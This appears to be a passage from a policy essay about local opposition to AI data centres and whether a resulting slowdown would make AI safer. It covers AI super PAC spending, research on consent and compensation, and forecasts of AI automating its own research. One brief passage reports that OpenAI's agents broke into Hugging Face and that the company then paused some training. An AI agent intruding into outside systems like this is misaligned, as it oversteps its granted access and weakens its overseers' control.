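| Promise | Who could enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's community commitments | State regulators, for terms in an approved rate; towns, for terms in a contract | State tax incentives |
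| OpenAI's site plans | The same | Protection varies by site |
| Anthropic's electricity pledge | State regulators, for grid charges in an approved rate | Leased computing power |
| White House pledge | Nobody directly | Undefined terms |
| RAISE US | Funders and partners, through any agreements they sign | A worker who loses a job has no claim on the money |

The House passed a weak remedy, the Ratepayer Protection Act, on 16 September, after the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 in July. According to the committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026), the bill would make state regulators consider charging customers of 100 megawatts or more the full cost of the upgrades they need. Regulators could still reject the idea. Howland's *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (2026) reports analysts'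 view that the bill would largely reinforce what states were already doing.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules by funding two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

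Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Leading the Future, one of these super PACs, spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

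The two networks' most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and favoured regulation.

Neither network's overall win rate would be very informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by spending a little in many races that its preferred candidates are almost certain to win. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, for example, claimed 86 wins in 93 races but won only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The side backed by either industry had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).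 But crypto groups supplied about two-thirds of the money, so that total is a poor measure of how AI's spending performed.

These losses don't prove that AI money hurt candidates. Democrats won both chambers, and many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Few voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI. But the spending gave opponents something to campaign against. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who attacked AI super PAC money, won a seat in Utah's state Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

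### Why an offer of money can reduce support

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 people in and around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for storing low- and medium-level nuclear waste. Of those interviewed, 50.8% said they would accept the site. When the economists asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the community, support fell to 24.6% (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997).

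The researchers offered different people $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, and the amount made little difference. They then raised the offer for everyone who had refused, and only one person accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that payment had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Many people who had been willing to bear a burden for the country didn't want to sell their consent. The researchers also checked whether a generous offer had made the site seem more dangerous. Only about 6% of respondents saw such a link, which is some evidence against Garimella's suggestion that residents read a generous offer as a warning.

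The study has weaknesses. Everyone answered the two questions in the same order, so some people may have reacted to being asked again. The offer was also hypothetical. When the canton voted on a real proposal in 1995, most voters in Wolfenschiessen supported it, but the canton as a whole rejected it.

Residents probably feel less duty to host a private company's data centre than a national waste site, so payment has less of that duty to crowd out. Companies may still undermine themselves if they call a data centre a patriotic necessity and then offer residents cash to accept it. The electricity pledges partly avoid this problem because paying for a substation prevents a particular harm, which makes it look much less like a bribe than sending every household a cheque.

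### Towns that could say no

Finland and Sweden both found towns willing to accept the most dangerous kind of nuclear waste, spent reactor fuel. A 1987 Finnish law gave the host town an absolute veto. The waste company Posiva studied four places, and the council of one of them, Eurajoki, voted 20 to 7 to host the waste in January 2000. Parliament approved the choice the following year with three votes against.

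Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, first investigated two northern towns, Storuman and Malå, as possible sites for a repository. Residents voted no in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. It later narrowed its search to Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which already had nuclear facilities and wanted to be considered. In 2009 the nuclear industry agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two towns, with about three-quarters going to the town that did not get the repository. SKB chose Östhammar, and its council consented in 2020.

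Sweden therefore used a lot of money, but it was hard to mistake for a bribe because the town that took the waste received less. Sweden and Finland also let towns refuse, unlike the United States at Yucca Mountain. But Eurajoki and Östhammar also differed from Yucca Mountain in already having reactors, so many residents worked in the industry and had lived beside it for decades.

This approach is also slow. SKB took about 30 years to get from its first local studies to government approval, while a data centre developer might lose $550 million by opening one year late. But a developer could approach several towns at once, before buying land, and promise to leave any that voted no. An early refusal would cost far less than one after two years of design work and lawsuits.

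### When residents own a share

Residents of the Scottish island of Gigha own several wind turbines and spend the profits locally. *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?* (Warren and McFadyen, 2010) compared the islanders with people in nearby Kintyre, where companies owned the wind farms. The islanders were more positive about wind power, but most people in both places supported it. *Local acceptance of renewable energy* (Musall and Kuik, 2011) found a similar advantage for a partly community-owned wind farm in eastern Germany.

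Comparing two places can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of other differences between them. Gigha's residents, for example, had bought their island in 2002, so they were already used to running things together.

Denmark tried to create the same effect by law. From 2009, wind developers had to offer at least 20% of the shares in a project to people living nearby. In *Distributive fairness and local acceptance of wind turbines* (2020), Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen found that this and other payments did little to increase acceptance, and that some residents saw them as bribes. The likely reason for the difference is that people on Gigha chose to build their turbines, while Danish residents were offered shares in projects that others had already planned. A town offered shares in a data centre would be much like the Danish communities unless it also had a say in whether and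 where the centre was built.

### Fair procedure and the loss of trust

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He found that their views of the police and courts depended more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on whether they got what they wanted. They cared about having a chance to speak, dealing with a neutral decision-maker, and being treated with respect. This gives developers some hope, because people who lose an argument may still accept the result. But Tyler studied authorities that most people already thought had a right to decide, and many residents don't think an AI company has that right.

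The timing of consultation also affects how fair people think a process is. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) set students a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who commented beforehand rated the process fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards, then those who could not comment. Late consultation may therefore be better than none, at least among students with little at stake.

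Trust is easier to lose than to gain. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked 103 students how 45 invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a local nuclear plant. Bad news generally had a much stronger effect than good news. Slovic suggested that this is partly because an accident or a lie is a definite event, while years of safe operation are hard to notice. He also suggested that people find bad news more believable, and that those who distrust a company tend to avoid the contact that might change their minds.

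The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had been given legal authority to shut the plant if they thought it unsafe. The students were reacting to short descriptions, not real events, but the result fits the experience of Finland and Sweden. People seem to trust a company more when they have some protection beyond its promises.

### Secrecy agreements

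Many data centre developers ask officials to sign secrecy agreements before discussing a project. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres. Companies have some reason for secrecy, since news of a large buyer can push up land prices and reveal their plans to competitors. But residents often learn about a project after officials have spent months negotiating it, and even an honest official may then seem to be working for the developer.

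The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from finding out how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up in 2022 after 13 months, and the records showed that Google was using more than a quarter of its water. That figure would have caused concern anyway, but the lawsuit also gave people a reason to wonder what else the city and Google were hiding.

Microsoft now promises to publish water use for each of its American data centre regions. Figures for individual sites would be more useful to neighbours. Developers could also promise to stop using secrecy agreements, which would cost little compared with a delayed project. A developer could still keep its land negotiations private for a short, fixed period, then disclose its name, power demand and water demand before asking officials for any commitment.

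### Do the industry's own warnings turn people against it?

Some people in the AI industry blame its poor reputation on its own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly predicted large losses of office jobs. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya told Axios that the job apocalypse was overblown and that AI could create more work than it destroys. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that well-known people did a lot of damage by telling frightening stories about AI.

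Others think the public understands its situation quite well. AI companies expect enormous profits, while other people may lose their jobs, live beside data centres or pay higher bills, with little say in any of it. Liz Shuler, who leads the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, supports RAISE US but warned in its launch announcement about technology "forced on workers without their input and consent". On this view, a more cheerful message would fail because people object to the situation itself.

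Warnings have some effect on public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, though immediate harms still worried them more. The experiments tested the effect of a single headline, so they don't measure how years of warnings have changed opinion.

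The warnings probably explain little of the opposition to data centres. That opposition rose quickly in 2026 while Americans' expectations of AI barely changed, and opponents mostly mentioned resources, costs and local life. The warnings are more likely to have affected views about jobs, since more Americans now expect AI to reduce employment. But people also hear from employers about layoffs and see what AI can do at work, so it is hard to know how much executives' predictions added to that expectation.

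A company whose leaders expect serious harm takes a risk if it stays silent. If the harm came, people would discover that the company had known, which is the sort of event Slovic found most damaging to trust. A company can make its warnings easier to accept by supporting measures that go against its own interests. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Critics can reasonably ask why a company that predicts so much harm is building the technology. Anthropic usually answers that others would build it less carefully, a claim people have to take largely on trust.

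### Giving the public a say over AI itself

Developers have also tried asking the public how AI models should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for one of Anthropic's models. Participants proposed rules on a website and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers combined the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

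The experiment showed that public input need not make a model worse, but it gave the public little power. The model was for research only. Anthropic later added one of the project's principles, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways for the public to help set AI's rules. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge model responses, compared their views with its published rules, and changed some of them. At both companies, staff chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

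Critics have long called this kind of exercise "tokenism", the term the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein used in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) for consultation without any guarantee of influence. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make its decisions look more democratic than they are. Abiri argues in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that rules for AI need to come from a political community if people are to see them as their own. A thousand survey respondents do not form such a community, even if they represent the population well.

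The companies have a partial defence. People around the world use their models, so it isn't obvious whose vote should count, and a majority might choose rules that are unsafe or unfair to a minority. These are good reasons to limit what the public can decide, but they don't justify giving the company the final word on everything else.

A citizens' assembly could go further. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence and debate before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of an assembly on climate change "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's response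 about 3 out of 10 on average.

Belgium held a panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens on AI in 2024, but its recommendations were only advisory. A company that wanted to give an assembly real influence could say in advance which of the assembly's decisions it would follow, and let an independent body choose the questions and experts. It could also give outsiders the power to delay a model's release, much like the citizens' board in Slovic's study. No leading developer appears to have done this. Even if one did, it might win little consent for data centres, because a vote on how a chatbot behaves would give a town no control over whether one is built nearby.

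## Would a slowdown caused by public refusal make AI safer?

Public refusal would probably make AI only a little safer unless governments used the delay to regulate how laboratories develop it. Refusal mostly slows deployment, whereas the people most worried about catastrophe fear development. They think a company might train a system that nobody can control before researchers know how to make it safe. Blocking data centres slows development too, but probably by months rather than years.

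Slower deployment has some safety benefits of its own. Criminals have fewer chances to misuse a model that few people can buy, and an AI system's mistakes can't hurt patients in a hospital that never adopted it. But laboratories and governments also learn from public use. If a company keeps its strongest models to itself, outsiders are less likely to notice small failures before a large one occurs.

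### How much AI research AI already does

A laboratory that lost its customers could still use its models to build better ones. In the complete version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors, which then do the same job better. In the autumn of 2026, the leading laboratories gave different accounts of how close they were to this.

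In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day of human work, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. But people still set the priorities, and they had stepped in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

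A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

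Google DeepMind was more cautious at first. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may use different definitions. For example, an AI system that fixes bugs in its successor's training code contributes to self-improvement, even if the whole project takes as long as before.

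The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the tests. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

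Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear answers make AI look far more capable than it is at real research. One projection from such tests implied that, by September, the best models could complete with 80% reliability tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which would put those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

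Naam's figures and METR's can both be roughly right. An agent that often fails can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot, but a laboratory couldn't leave it to work alone. On this evidence, laboratories could continue their research for some time despite public refusal, but they would still need their own staff.

AI researchers can refuse in a way most citizens can't, by stopping work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement called "Pacing the frontier", in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Signing a statement is much easier than stopping work, though, and researchers will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their job.

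### What laboratories still need from customers

If customers left, a laboratory could at first give its researchers the computing power that had served them. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and about $2 billion on running models for customers. Moving the customers' share to research would have increased research computing by 40%. If a laboratory's research computing normally quadruples every year, that increase equals only three months' growth. Even if customers now use half of a laboratory's computing power, moving all of it to research would equal about six months' growth.

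A laboratory can quickly move computing power from restricted work to other projects, as OpenAI did in August. It had restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for the affected kind of Astra training fell by a further 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the computing power this freed went to other models. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". This was one week at one company, and the other models may have been less useful for research. Still, it suggests that a laboratory can use nearly as much computing power after a ban on one use of AI as it did before.

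Over several years the loss of customers would matter much more, because someone has to pay for new data centres. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in August that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital spending. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the central reason for investing anyway. Investors are therefore already funding progress that revenue from customers does not yet cover.

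Funding for AI research may not last long if customers start to leave. Google could continue to pay for research from its advertising business, but a laboratory with no other business would need very patient investors. A consumer boycott could therefore slow development more than most zoning disputes do. There is no sign of a boycott, though, and many people who dislike AI use it regularly.

### How long a shortage of computing power would delay progress

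An invented example helps to show how much blocked data centres might slow development. A laboratory wants to train a model with 100 times as much compute as its largest model today. If the compute available for training grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The laboratory needs 3.3 years at fourfold growth. If local opposition reduces growth to threefold, the laboratory needs 4.2 years, about ten months longer.

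But better algorithms also let a laboratory get more from the same computers. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, the computing power today's methods would need to achieve the same result. If algorithms independently add a factor of three each year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year without the opposition and ninefold with it. Reaching 100 times today's effective compute then takes 1.9 years without the opposition and 2.1 years with it, a delay of about three months.

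| What happens to algorithms | Wait at fourfold compute growth | Wait at threefold compute growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't improve | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| They add a factor of three a year | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 3 months |
| They add a factor of three, but slow down in proportion to compute | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 6 months |
| They improve twice as fast, adding a factor of nine | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 6 weeks |

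These growth rates are realistic, though uncertain. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. It also estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of nearly three a year. The uncertainty range was five to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

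Both estimates mostly predate the use of AI agents in research, so algorithms may now be improving faster. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

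Public competitions, however, had not shown the same change by August. In two of them, contestants try to train a small language model or an image classifier to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Some recent records used AI-generated ideas, but *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the rate of improvement. This may be because the best methods are secret or because improvements on small models are running out.

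The main objection to the three-month figure is that researchers need compute to test ideas for better algorithms, and some ideas work only on large models. In 2025 a team at MIT led by Hans Gundlach found that much of the past improvement in algorithms came from changes whose benefits grew with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI also says that compute limits its research, and that this limit may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

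The third row of the table accounts for this by slowing algorithmic progress in proportion to compute, which doubles the delay to six months. A shortage of this size would probably cause a delay of three to six months, unless AI greatly speeds up the search for algorithms.

A drop from fourfold to threefold growth is also larger than any slowdown public opposition has yet caused. It would leave a laboratory with 25% less training compute after one year and 44% less after two. If training compute stopped growing entirely while algorithms still improved threefold a year, the laboratory would need 4.2 years to reach its target, a delay of more than two years. It could shorten that delay by moving compute from serving customers to training.

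### The case for a slowdown

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, points out that safety research takes time. In some plausible futures, AI will become dangerous before researchers can make it safe, and only a slowdown would prevent a disaster. He thinks anyone who accepts this possibility but rejects every kind of slowdown is in effect planning to let people die in those futures. The time available for safety research will still matter even if AI is doing most of it by then.

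Even a few months could help the institutions that oversee AI. METR's assessment of one company took 11 weeks, so six extra months would allow two more. Legislators could also use the time to decide what laboratories must disclose about models they use only internally. They already have reason to do so, because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

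Some people inside the industry want a slowdown too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and for mandatory safety rules.

Supporters also hope that a moratorium would set a precedent. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the belief that restraining a valuable technology would be radical or futile. She lists technologies that caution has slowed, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and human cloning. She also criticises the habit of treating any temporary delay as worthless.

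Carlsmith argues that the common case against restraint, that a country's rivals would continue, depends on how dangerous a race would be. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The table also uses invented values for the outcomes: 100 for a surviving world that your country leads, 50 for one that its rival leads, 75 for one they share, and zero for extinction. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of winning.

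| Expected value for your country | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country goes slowly** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **Your country rushes** | 50 | 35 |

Your country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival rushes or goes slowly, so if both are going slowly, neither has a reason to break the truce. But this depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If your government valued a world led by its rival at 0 and a shared one at 50, going slowly together would be worth only 45, and it would rush.

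Public refusal is a clumsy way to reach the better outcome, in which both countries slow down. Ohio voters who block a data centre do so regardless of what China does, so the Chinese government has little reason to slow down in return. Their refusal could help only if American leaders used it to show that they were serious about a joint agreement.

### The case against data centre moratoriums

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people concerned only with catastrophic risk should oppose a moratorium. He wrote it soon after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill for a nationwide moratorium. Leicht thinks a pause would put at risk the fairly fortunate conditions in which AI is developing: democracies control most of the supply chain, several private companies compete for the lead, and progress depends on huge data centres that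 governments can watch.

A ban on new data centres would leave the existing ones running. Laboratories could move computing power from customers to research, improve their algorithms and arrange electricity for later sites, so a one-year freeze might delay the most advanced models by only a few months. Supporters of a freeze can answer that the effect grows with time, because each data centre that isn't built puts laboratories further behind where they would have been. The calculation above supports both sides, because by its estimate a small shortage achieves little but a long and complete freeze could delay progress by years.

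Development might also continue in countries where voters and journalists have less influence over it. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by restricting chip exports, but Leicht doubts that export controls would stop existing chips from accumulating elsewhere or new supply chains from forming. He considers an enforceable treaty essential but thinks any one country could undermine it by refusing to join, because AI development could move there.

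Leicht's most original point is that passing a moratorium first could delay the treaty. The coalition against data centres includes people worried about jobs, bills, water and the power of technology companies, and nearly all of these groups are larger than the one worried about catastrophe. If Congress ever passed a moratorium, bargaining would probably have removed the parts that matter most for safety, such as limits on internal development. Politicians facing an election would then claim a victory and leave the treaty for later.

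Carlsmith also worries that power could move to authoritarian governments, and that a poorly designed pause could cause a backlash without improving safety. He is fairly pessimistic about national regulation, and more so about international agreements. But he thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. He and Leicht disagree more about whether restraint is worth trying than about what could go wrong.

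The last main objection is that AI safety could become a partisan cause. Leicht expected moderate politicians to distance themselves from the moratorium and perhaps from safety in general. He reports that within hours, moderate Democrats in the Senate called the proposal "idiocy" and "China First."

Events since then have partly contradicted Leicht. New York's governor has paused permits for large data centres, and Texas and Ohio have elected governors who campaigned for pauses, so the idea is no longer fringe. But New York's pause depends on an environmental study, not on rules for AI. That fits Leicht's other prediction, that mainstream politicians would adopt the popular complaints and omit catastrophic risk.

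The danger of partisan division also looks smaller in the polls than in Congress, since majorities of both parties oppose local data centres. It could grow if Republicans came to see safety rules as part of a Democratic campaign against building data centres.

Leicht would prefer to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build a system of independent audits, and only then choose targeted restrictions based on what the auditors find. He thinks this could take months to years. The plan is sensible if dangerous systems are several years away, but it could finish too late if AI takes over most AI research in 2027.

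### Compute overhang

A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends, because computing power or know-how accumulates in the meantime. This accumulation is called compute overhang. If governments banned large training runs for two years but companies kept building data centres, the compute available for training could grow 16-fold, at fourfold a year. The first model trained after the ban could then use all of it. Safety researchers would have had two more years to work, but without the intermediate models whose smaller failures might have warned them.

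A ban on data centre construction carries less of this risk because the computers never go into operation. Companies could still stockpile chips or prepare power supplies, but chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a chipmaker that can't sell its chips has little reason to make more. Unused know-how would not accumulate much either, because laboratories could use each new algorithm on their existing computers right away.

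Leicht says there is little or no compute overhang today because laboratories already use about as much compute as they can get. A construction ban would keep them in that position, so his worry about overhang applies better to a ban on training than to the construction moratorium he was criticising. A rush to build after the moratorium could still make progress much faster than before.

Public refusal could create a different kind of overhang. If people reject AI at work, in schools and on the roads while laboratories continue to improve it, the gap widens between what AI can do and what society has prepared for. Carlsmith mentions the danger that civilisation will not have adapted to accumulated progress. A laboratory might then release, within a few months, abilities that would otherwise have arrived over several years. Safety advocates therefore have a reason to be wary of slowing deployment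 without also slowing development.

### Could regulation slow AI as it slowed nuclear power?

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in 2023 that stopping dangerous AI might not require a world government or mass surveillance. He noted that ordinary regulation has sometimes nearly halted progress in one industry, such as nuclear power, while the rest of society carried on. Progress in AI could also nearly halt if its rules became strict enough.

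The history of nuclear power supports part of this argument, since opponents made American reactors slower and more expensive to build without winning a national ban. But regulation did the most damage when the industry was already losing customers, whereas AI companies can still sell almost all the computing power they build.

AI is also harder to slow in this way because researchers can get better results from existing computers, whereas nuclear engineers can't improve a reactor much without building a new one. Data centres go through local hearings, as reactors did, but the United States also licensed each reactor's design and operation, and nobody yet needs a licence to train an AI model. Heninger's comparison would be much closer if Congress required laboratories to prove that a model was safe before training it or using it internally.

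### What the timeline forecasts leave out

The best-known forecasts of AI progress mostly leave out political limits. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario AI 2027, updates its forecasts every few months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

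Such forecasts can also change quickly for technical reasons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only a 50% chance that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2029. The November change followed METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it relies heavily on evidence from one company, much of it secret.

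Public refusal could influence these forecasts indirectly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected training compute to grow more slowly, and a shortage of permitted sites could be one cause. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also used AI companies' revenue to estimate when coding would be automated, so a fall in public use would affect that estimate. Neither approach gives a probability that voters or officials will intervene.

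Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* similarly describes what would happen "if scaling persists to 2030", which is different from predicting that it will.

These conditions are reasonable, since people use such forecasts to decide whether to intervene, and a forecast that already assumed their intervention would be confusing. But readers often repeat the dates without the conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that some milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 48%. In practice, the chance of such a slowdown is very hard to estimate.

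Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. But he notes that governments could stop the laboratories, or the laboratories could choose to stop.

### Planning for sudden changes

A technical trend gives planners some warning, but an election can change the outlook in a day. Planning for the average outcome would be a mistake. If there is a one-in-four chance of a political slowdown that adds eight months, the average gain is two months, but safety researchers will get either eight months or nothing.

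Researchers should therefore plan the most urgent work as if no delay is coming, including protecting models from theft, detecting agents that break their rules, and testing systems before laboratories use them for research. They should also plan in advance how to use the extra time if a slowdown happens, such as by repeating METR's assessment at other companies or studying failures that laboratories did not take the time to examine properly.

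OpenAI's summer pause was a slowdown with a safety purpose. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. During that time, most of the computing power it used for the restricted Astra experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. A zoning dispute doesn't direct computing power to safety work, and a laboratory left short of it might cut its safety research too.

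Safety advocates could reduce that risk by preparing legislation before the next wave of public anger. A moratorium bill could require laboratories to report on their internal use of AI, reserve some computing power for safety research, and give independent evaluators access. OpenAI already says companies should have to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement. Leicht warns that if advocates wait until a bill is moving, larger groups may already have settled its contents.

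Officials should plan for a pause to end suddenly. England lifted its fracking ban in 2022 and restored it within weeks, and a new American president or governor could reverse a data centre moratorium just as quickly. They could limit the rush that followed by approving new sites in stages, with a safety review after each one. Rules about how laboratories develop and use their models would need to stay in force after construction resumed.
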